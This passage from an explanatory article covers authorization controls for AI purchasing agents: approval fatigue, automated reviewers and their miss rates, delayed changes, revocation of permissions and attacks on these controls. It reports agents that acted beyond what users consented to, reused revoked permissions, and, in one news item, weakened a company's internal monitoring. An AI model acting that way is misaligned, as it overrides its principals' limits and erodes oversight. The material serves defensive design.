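The researchers then gave the models accurate information to see what would fix each error. A note stating who was owed the promise cut unauthorized release from 64% to 10% in Qwen3.8-27B but raised override from 53% to 74% in Gemma. The note still described the promise as open after the creditor had cancelled it. When the researchers added a line recording valid releases, Gemma's override rate fell to 32%.

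### A ledger that the agent keeps

A real agent doesn't receive perfect notes, so the researchers had five of the models each maintain a ledger. Each model could record who it owed a promise to and change the promise's status, and it saw the ledger after every message.

| Model | Override without ledger | Override with ledger | Invalid releases recorded, ledger only | Invalid releases recorded, ledger and policy |
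|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67% | 6% | 67% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 53% | 4% | 84% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | 24% | 85% | 68% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21% | 0% | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 4% | 0% | 77% | 1% |

*Results with a ledger. The override rates are for runs without a policy.*

The ledger almost eliminated override in four of the models. But without a policy on who may release a promise, the models recorded between 42% and 85% of invalid cancellations as valid. They then acted on these records, so unauthorized release rose. In Qwen3.5-9B, it went from 9% to 67% after subtracting the rate at which the model dropped promises that nobody had cancelled.

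Adding the policy nearly stopped GPT-6 Luna and Qwen3.8-27B from recording invalid releases, but two of the smaller models still recorded about half or more of them. GPT-6 Luna gave a fully correct response in 83% of cases with the ledger and policy, compared with 49% with the policy alone. The other models improved by only 4 to 10 percentage points, which could be chance.

Every speaker in the experiment was a genuine team member, and none tried to deceive the agent. An attacker could be more successful at getting a commitment released by impersonating the creditor. The registry software should therefore mark the Friday report commitment as released only after the supplier's account manager confirms the release from a verified account.

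### Human approval

The simplest way to handle exceptions to the spending limit is to have an employee approve or reject each one. This works only if the employee pays attention. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts, and that they paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew, a pattern known as approval fatigue. The figure includes prompts for harmless actions, so it doesn't mean that users would approve 93% of harmful ones.

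Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how often people approved agent actions that nobody had requested. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these extra actions. Those who decided only when a model referred an action to them approved 46%.

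A third group first chose a rule for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They could pick "allow", "ask" or "never", and they picked "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the software asked them, they approved 67% of the extra actions overall and the lounge pass 61% of the time. Yan describes this as a gap between a preference and a commitment, since an "ask" rule settles nothing in advance. The approval rates aren't directly comparable, because the third group saw only the actions for which they had chosen "ask". The participants also weren't risking their own money.

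People approve requests for reasons other than trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals by software workers may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make the effect clear. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could do almost anything.

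*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it, so even an attentive approver may lack it. An employee who receives a request for five chairs at $120 each can't tell that the agent has already bought five for the same office unless the form shows earlier orders. The paper also cites work on "approval laundering", where the action taken differs from the one the user approved. The guard can prevent this by comparing the supplier, items and price of the final order with those on the approval.

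The form can also make a better decision easier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists systems that ask for one decision on a whole plan and others that let the user edit an action before approving it. With editing, an employee could reduce an order from ten chairs to eight instead of having to approve or reject all ten.

### An approver who rarely refuses

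Suppose the guard sends orders above $500 to an employee instead of refusing them. With the same invented figures as before, the employee reviews 205 orders a year, at $5 per review. Of these, 200 are legitimate, and the employee approves them all. The other five are bad and would cost an average of $3,000 each.

| Arrangement | Bad orders refused | Loss from bad orders | Reviews or refusals | Total |
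|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0% | $15,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| Approver who rarely refuses | 7% | $13,950 | $1,025 | $14,975 |
| Moderately careful approver | 60% | $6,000 | $1,025 | $7,025 |
| Very careful approver | 90% | $1,500 | $1,025 | $2,525 |
| Fixed $500 cap | 100% | $0 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

*Invented yearly costs.*

An employee who approves 93% of bad orders saves the company $25 a year compared with no cap. The employee has to stop at least 54% of bad orders to do better than the fixed cap. The groups in Yan's study refused between 33% and 60% of the extra actions.

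The company can't tell from the overall approval rate whether an approver is careful. A perfect approver would approve 200 of the 205 requests, or 97.6%, more than the 93% Anthropic reported. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends submitting test requests with serious mistakes and blocking them before they take effect. If the employee caught 20 out of 20 such requests, the company could be 95% confident that the true miss rate for similar requests was below about 14%.

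An attacker who controls the agent can already spend up to $500 per order without approval. Requesting $3,000 gains the attacker more on average only if the employee approves more than one in six fraudulent requests. The attacker therefore has little reason to ask a careful employee for approval, but the $500 cap offers almost no protection if the employee rarely refuses.

Sending fewer requests may help the approver concentrate. Raising the threshold from $500 to $1,000 would reduce the employee's requests to 44 a year, though one bad $900 order would get through without review. Anthropic took a similar approach in Claude Code by letting the agent work freely inside a restricted area, which cut permission prompts by 84%.

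### Automated approval

A model can also stand in for the approver. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that reviews actions that could do real damage. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain hidden instructions.

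A quick first check flags anything suspicious, and the model then reasons more carefully about the flagged actions. Anthropic tested it on three sets of actions:

| Test | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions: wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went too far: missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data: missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

*Results from Anthropic.*

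The second check removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewing model had recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Agents can make the same mistake about their own permissions. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*.

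Anthropic doesn't recommend replacing careful human review of high-stakes systems with automated approval. The purchasing company could use it to reject obviously bad requests before they reach the employee. The guard would still require the employee's approval for every exception, so a mistake by the model couldn't raise the limit.

### Approval by two people

The company could require two employees to approve each exception. If their mistakes are independent, both would approve 1% of bad requests when each approves 10%, and 86% when each approves 93%.

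Requiring two approvals also delays legitimate orders when someone is away. Letting any two of three employees approve a request reduces this problem:

| Approvals required | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests handled promptly |
|---|---|---|
| One employee | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |

*Each employee approves 10% of bad requests and is available 90% of the time, independently of the others.*

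Two approvals may not be independent. The second employee may assume that the first has checked the order, and the same forged invoice can fool both. The company can make them less likely to make the same mistake by giving them different checks. One could confirm with the office that it needs the chairs, while the other calls the supplier on a number from the company's own records. The employees also need separate accounts that the agent can't use, or someone with one stolen password could give both approvals.

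### Waiting periods and changes that only tighten

A waiting period delays an approved change. If an employee raises the payment limit to $5,000, the software could notify the finance department and apply the new limit 48 hours later unless someone objects. A person who fakes an emergency then can't get a larger payment immediately. If the chance of noticing a fraudulent change is 50% each day, the chance of catching it is 75% after two days and over 99% after seven.

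The delay helps only if somebody reads the notices. An attacker could request a change just before a holiday, or hide it among many harmless ones. Emergency changes also have to wait. If the company adds a faster procedure for them, attackers will try to use it instead, so it needs tight limits, such as one order of up to $1,000.

A waiting period can also make the cap more believable in a negotiation. A supplier who has to sell the chairs today can't wait for the company to raise its limit, though a patient supplier still can.

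Changes that make a rule stricter don't need the same delay. Lowering the limit from $500 to $400 can't authorize any order the guard would have refused before, so the software could accept such changes at once, which is useful when someone suspects an attack. It should first check that the new rule allows nothing the old one prohibited. This is easy for a single number but harder for rules that refer to earlier actions.

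If the limit could only go down, mistakes would accumulate, and an attacker could stop all purchases by setting it to zero. A stricter rule may be safer in one respect but can also break a promise to act. If someone bans the agent from sending email, for example, the supplier won't get its Friday report. The software should therefore look for active promises that a new restriction would block and alert an employee before those promises fall due.

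### Upgrade keys

Smart contracts raise the same problem. Nobody can normally change a contract's code once it is on the blockchain, so a bug could be permanent. Developers often get around this by using two contracts. The first holds the money and forwards each request to the second, which contains the rules. Whoever has the upgrade key, a secret code that authorizes changes, can replace the second contract.

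An upgrade key lets developers fix bugs, but anyone who steals it can write new rules and take the money. A supplier who checks the current code also has to find out who can replace it. Projects can reduce the danger by requiring several keys, adding a waiting period, or letting holders of the project's digital tokens vote on changes.

Voting can also fail if an attacker can borrow enough money to get the necessary votes, as happened at the cryptocurrency project Beanstalk in April 2022. Beanstalk's emergency procedure let a proposal take effect immediately if it was at least a day old and had two thirds of the votes. The attacker submitted a proposal to transfer the project's funds and waited a day. Then, in a single transaction, the attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get the votes, passed the proposal, took the funds and repaid the loan. The project lost about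 $182 million, and the attacker kept roughly $80 million.

The attacker didn't have to break Beanstalk's voting rules. The waiting period came before the vote, so nobody had time to respond after the proposal passed. A delay between the vote and the transfer would have given people a chance to stop the transfer. Counting only votes held for some time would have prevented the attacker from using votes borrowed for a single transaction.

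The company's own channel can fail in a similar way if its settings are easier to change than the limit. Two-person approval gives no protection if one administrator can add a new approver, and a 48-hour delay gives none if someone can set it to zero with immediate effect. Changes to the list of approvers or the waiting period therefore need to pass at least the same checks as an increase in the limit.

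## Making a revocation take effect in time

Suppose the finance department let the purchasing agent spend up to $5,000 per order while the company furnished a new office. At noon on Tuesday, someone in the department with the authority to revoke this permission did so, returning the limit to $500. A $3,000 order could still go through that afternoon. The software may not have recorded the revocation, or it may still show the old permission to the model. The order may have passed its check just before noon. The agent may also have shared the permission with another agent that the revocation hasn't reached.

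### Revocations that nobody records

Many agents keep policies in a memory system, which stores facts from earlier conversations and returns the relevant ones later. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tested whether a revocation takes effect in five of these systems. Each of the nine scenarios replaced an old rule with a new one. In most, the new rule prohibited something the old one allowed, such as releasing software after a single review.

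In one test, the researchers gave the systems ordinary text saying that the new rule replaced the old one. Three systems (cognee, langmem and mem0) stored both rules but never marked the old one as revoked. Graphiti marked it in four of the nine scenarios and Zep in six.

The company would have the same problem if a manager wrote "the office move is finished, so we're back to the normal limit" in a chat. A form that changes the stored limit directly avoids the problem, as it does with memories that misstate permissions.

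Often nobody revokes a temporary permission. An agent may need access to a file for one step of a task but keep it until the end. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a guard that removes the permission when the step is over. PORTICO refused all ten attempts to reuse a permission afterwards. A comparison system that granted the same permissions but never removed them allowed all ten, and both systems completed the tasks equally well. The purchasing company could end the $5,000 limit automatically when it closes the office move in its project records.

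### Revoked rules that still reach the model

Some memory systems keep a revoked rule and mark it as invalid, so people can later check which rule applied on a given date. In a second test, Shen and colleagues stored the old rule as already revoked and then asked an ordinary question about the subject. They left out Zep because it doesn't allow this. Langmem and cognee had deleted the old rule, and mem0 filtered it out by default.

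Graphiti returned both rules, and so did mem0 with its filter off. In every scenario, both systems ranked the revoked rule above its replacement. Shen and colleagues suggest that the search methods favored the revoked rules because those rules used more absolute wording.

The researchers gave nine models the text of both rules without dates or revocation marks. The models chose the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Individual models' rates ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the more capable models did no better.

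| Defense | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| Telling the model to ignore outdated facts | 37.2% |
| Filter on the model's chosen action | 18.1% |
| Returning only records not marked as revoked | 0% |

*Results for Graphiti and for mem0 without its default filter, from Shen and colleagues.*

Telling the model to ignore outdated facts made little difference because it couldn't identify which rule was outdated. The filter on actions did better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked rules, which a filter in real use might not have. Returning only current records solved the problem in this test, but it can't help with Zep, which recorded some revocations in the first test without reporting them to the application.

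An agent's own notes can also bring a revoked rule back. If an agent acts on the old rule and saves its decision, the note counts as a current record, so the filter lets it through. When the researchers saved such notes directly in Graphiti, later agents chose the unsafe action in 72% to 83% of runs, even with the filter on. When Graphiti's software selected which notes to keep, it discarded most of them, and the rate was 8% to 13%.

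Asking a second agent to review the decision didn't help much either. Without the filter, a reviewer using the same memory made the same unsafe choice 96.3% of the time.

The purchasing agent's spending limit doesn't have this weakness if the guard reads the current limit from its own records. Filtering the memory matters more for rules that depend on the model's judgment, such as those about what it may tell a supplier.

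### The gap between the check and the action

Even a guard with accurate records can act on an outdated answer. Suppose the $3,000 order passes its check at 11:59 and then waits for the supplier's website to respond. The finance department revokes the permission at noon, and the order goes out at 12:01.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 security advisories about since-fixed flaws in three agent products (OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code). In five of them, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. OpenClaw, for example, could run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it.

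In the other 12 advisories, nothing had changed, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. For instance, Cursor could show the user a command without its arguments and then run it with them. The advisories don't show how common such flaws are, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

Santos-Grueiro proposes a rule called commit-time authorization. At the moment an action takes effect, at least one complete and current justification must cover exactly that action. A justification can have up to five parts:

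- a permission that nobody has revoked
- the facts the permission depended on, which must still be true
- any earlier steps that had to happen first
- a match between the approved action and the one about to happen
- a task or route that nobody has cancelled

All the parts must belong to the same justification. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket when the ticket is at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it.

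| | Still in force? | Given for the current version? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4 | No | Yes |

A program that checks separately for an approval in force and an approval for the current version will find one of each and allow the change. Commit-time authorization refuses the change because no approval in force covers version 8, the current version. The program's error appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in the 17 advisories.

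The service that carries out the action has to make the final check in the same indivisible step as the action. Otherwise a revocation could arrive between the check and the action, just as a second order can arrive between checking a shared budget and updating it.

### Agents that lose their approval partway through

Santos-Grueiro tested the rule on coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the new code. After an agent had read its approval to publish to the live system, the researchers revoked the approval without telling the agent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each attempted this task four times.

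Without a check on the approval, the publishing service accepted all 12 changes whose approval had been revoked, and the code in each passed its tests. With commit-time authorization, the service accepted none of them, but it still accepted all 12 changes in a separate set of runs where the approval remained valid.

The unprotected service's result was expected, since it never checked the approval. The agents' responses to a refusal are more informative. In 11 of the 12 protected runs, they published, as instructed, to a test system for which they had separate approval. In the other run, the agent stopped. Two weaker models rarely got as far as publishing.

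Telling the agent about a revocation also helps. In another test, the researchers changed an approval or a related fact while a model was working on one of 18 tasks. Each model made 36 runs without notice of the change and 36 with it. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task with an unauthorized action in 25 of the runs without notice and in one of the runs with it. For Sonnet 5.5, the number fell from 30 to none.

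Giving the models a tool to check the status themselves was less reliable. GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the status changed in 34 of 36 runs, and its unauthorized completions fell to two. Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12, and its unauthorized completions fell to 22. Even an agent that always checks can miss a revocation that arrives just after its check, so the service still has to make the final check.

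Santos-Grueiro's monitor added little delay. The approval check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than in a simpler program that enforced the same policy. The whole process, from checking the approval to making the change, took about 47 to 57 milliseconds.

A single indivisible step isn't possible when one service holds the approvals and another carries out the action. The approval service can instead issue a reservation that is valid for one exact action and expires quickly. But if the finance department revokes the permission right after that, the order can still go through until the reservation expires.

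A shorter expiry time reduces this risk but blocks more legitimate work. In one test, 16 programs made changes to separate items at the same time. All the changes went through when reservations lasted one second, but only 95.5% did when they lasted a tenth of a second.

### Which facts to check again

*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (Shu, 2026) describes a similar method. When the system approves an action, it creates a single-use code from the exact action and the facts that justified it, such as who gave permission and which policy applied. Just before the action takes effect, the software compares the code with the current facts and refuses the action if anything relevant has changed.

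If an approval lapses but another covers the same action, commit-time authorization can switch to the other approval, whereas boundary-state control ties the action to the facts recorded in its code.

Shu tested the method on 10,302 actions proposed by agents. A separate program changed the circumstances after approval, which made 4,403 of them invalid.

| What the system checked | Invalid actions allowed |
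|---|---|
| Only the original approval | 100% |
| Whether the action had changed | 60.5% |
| Whether the permission or policy had changed | 39.0% |
| All of these facts | 0% |

*Results from Shu. Every version allowed all 5,899 valid actions.*

The perfect score covers only the kinds of change the code was designed to detect. On a broader set of 2,560 attacks from other researchers, boundary-state control allowed 25% of the invalid actions. Most of these failures involved facts the code left out, such as where data came from. The researchers who wrote the attacks also built a system, CONTINUITY, which allowed none of the invalid actions.

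Shu also tested a reimplementation of a commit-time check, which allowed 44.5%. Santos-Grueiro responds that this version used a different policy and a different final service, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better.

Including more facts can also block legitimate actions. An early version of Shu's system compared an internal identifier that other software sometimes regenerated, so it refused actions whose real authorization hadn't changed. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval covered one version of an entire ticket, so a change to an unrelated field invalidated the approval. The purchasing company should include the supplier, items, price and spending limit in the final check, but probably not the delivery instructions.

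### Checking every time or letting permissions expire

The final check needs current information, which may be on another computer. According to *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (Subramanian and Sengupta, 2026), a permission that a service can check offline is extremely hard to revoke, because the service has no way to receive notice of the revocation. Contacting a central service each time solves this but slows down every action. Subramanian and Sengupta consider the delay acceptable in most cases.

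The company could instead issue short-lived permissions that the agent has to renew. Services can check these offline, and a revocation takes effect at the next renewal at the latest. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a formula for the most actions that can happen after a revocation:

actions after revocation = actions per minute × lifetime in minutes

If a permission lasts five minutes and the agent uses it twice a minute, the agent can take up to ten actions after the revocation. The average is five if the revocation is equally likely to come at any point in the five minutes. If each action is a $5,000 order, ten could cost $50,000 unless a limit on total spending stops them.

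But an attacker who controls the agent won't necessarily keep to its usual pace. At 100 orders a minute, the same permission would allow 500 orders. The company can prevent this by limiting how many times the agent can use a permission before it has to renew it:

| Permission | Normal use | Attacker | Contacts with central service per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasts five minutes | 10 | 500 | 12 |
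| Lasts one minute | 2 | 100 | 60 |
| Allows five uses | 5 | 5 | 24 |
| Checked at every use | 0 | 0 | 120 |

*Maximum actions after a revocation, for an agent that normally acts twice a minute and an attacker who acts 100 times a minute. The last column assumes normal use. The last row assumes that the check and the action happen in one step.*

Parakhin simulated an agent that made 100 calls per time step. After a revocation, a permission that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 calls, while one limited to 50 uses allowed 50. The simulation followed the formula by design, so the result is little evidence of how real systems would behave. In a slower banking scenario, the limit on uses did no better than the time limit, averaging 32.3 unauthorized actions compared with 29.9.

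Limiting how many times a permission can be used doesn't control how harmful each use is. Parakhin notes that an attacker could save the remaining uses for the most damaging actions. An agent that rarely acts could also keep an old permission for weeks, so the company should set a time limit too.

### Permissions that agents pass on

The purchasing agent might pass part of its permission to a second agent that specializes in furniture. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the term "revocation replay" for when an agent keeps acting after someone has revoked its permission or an earlier permission from which it was derived. Revoking the purchasing agent's permission should therefore also stop the furniture agent.

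In Subramanian and Sengupta's design, each permission refers to the one it came from, so a service can follow the chain back to the user. If the user revokes the first permission, the service can refuse every agent further down the chain. This works only if the chain stays intact. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may contact a service with a credential that identifies the software it runs on but not the user, so the service can't tell whose permission to check.

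Another method requires each agent to prove regularly that its parent, the agent above it, is still active. Zhu and Wang, in their work on self-modifying agents, describe an existing system that uses this method to limit how long an agent can continue after losing its parent.

Revocation is more complicated when an agent has permission from two sources. Suppose the furniture agent works for both the purchasing and facilities departments. If purchasing revokes its permission, the agent should still be able to work for facilities. *VERA* (2026) proposes a way to revoke one link in a network of permissions without cutting off agents that still have valid permission from another source.

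When both departments support the work, *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires the software to move it explicitly to the permission that remains. Otherwise, the agent could keep using the purchasing department's revoked permission just because facilities still trusts the agent.

### Revocations that get stuck on the way

A revocation also has to reach every program that checks permissions. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) tested a system with eight gateways, which are programs that check tool calls against a local copy of the permissions. Each of two receivers collected revocations from a central service and passed them to four of the gateways.

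The researchers broke the connection between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver still stored and confirmed the revocation, so the central service recorded a successful delivery. But its four gateways kept accepting the old permission, and 112 of 225 calls took effect. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions and in a second set of 30. The researchers had assigned about half of the calls to those gateways, so the figure doesn't show how often such failures happen.

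Liu and colleagues argue that a revocation is complete only when every gateway has confirmed that it enforces the change and no prohibited action has taken effect during a set period. They tested this rule and two others on eight cases, only one of which was complete. A rule that relied on the receivers' confirmations wrongly counted the other seven as complete. One that relied on the gateways' confirmations got five cases wrong, and the full rule got none wrong. The full rule covers only the gateways on its list, so it can't detect one that the company has forgotten.

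### Work already under way

As with payments, stopping the agent may not stop work it has already started. Zhu and Wang's paper on long-running agents gives the example of an agent that has put a message in a queue and made a reservation with another company. The user cancels the task, revokes the agent's credentials and confirms that the program has ended, but another program can still read the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

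Their protocol handles this as follows:

1. A central record marks the permission as revoked, and the system stops issuing new permissions based on it.
2. Each service that can carry out an action starts refusing requests that rely on the old permission.
3. The services account for every such action they accepted before that point and every message still travelling between them.
4. The system reports that the revocation is complete only if nothing is missing. If it lacks information, it reports the result as indeterminate, however long it has waited.

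In a small test with no real outside services, a scheduled action still took effect when the only step taken was to cancel it. It also took effect when the central record had changed but the service hadn't yet started refusing requests. Once the service refused them, the action failed. If a supplier provided no information about its pending work, the result would be unknown.

A revocation can't undo an action that has taken effect. If the supplier accepted an order at 11:58, the company can ask to cancel it but may have to pay a fee. Information is even harder to take back. Parakhin points out that an agent that has read 50 records still has their contents after losing access to them. The company should therefore use the strictest checks for disclosing confidential information. It could accept five-minute permissions for orders that suppliers let it cancel.

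### When the revocation service is unreachable

When the central service is down, a guard can't check whether a permission is still valid. It can either fail open (accept the last known permission) or fail closed (refuse the action).

Failing open lets work continue, and most permissions will still be valid. But an attacker who controls the agent can exploit this by flooding the revocation service so that it can't respond. If the finance department then revokes the $5,000 limit, the guard will keep applying it.

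Failing closed prevents this, but it lets an attacker stop the company's purchases by flooding the service, even without control of the agent. Failing closed may also lead employees to use an emergency procedure with weaker checks.

Suppose the service is unavailable 0.1% of the time, or about nine hours a year. With 10,000 orders a year, failing closed would block about ten of them. Having an employee place those by hand, at $40 each, would cost $400, much less than a single $3,000 fraudulent order. But an attacker who kept the service down for a week could block about 190 orders, which would cost roughly $7,700 to place by hand. Failing closed looks better for ordinary outages, but it gives attackers a reason to cause longer ones.

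Short-lived permissions fall between the two. The agent can work until its permission expires and then has to stop. In the earlier example, an attacker could place up to ten orders at the agent's normal pace after a revocation, and then the outage would block legitimate orders too.

Liu and colleagues don't recommend one rule for every system, but they suggest that work with serious consequences could pause until the gateways confirm a revocation. During an outage, the purchasing company could let its agent keep placing orders under $100, up to a fixed total stored in the guard, and block larger ones. It could also let the agent send the Friday report, because blocking all email would break its promise to the supplier. An attacker could still spend the full total through small orders, so the company should set it no higher than it can afford to lose in each outage.
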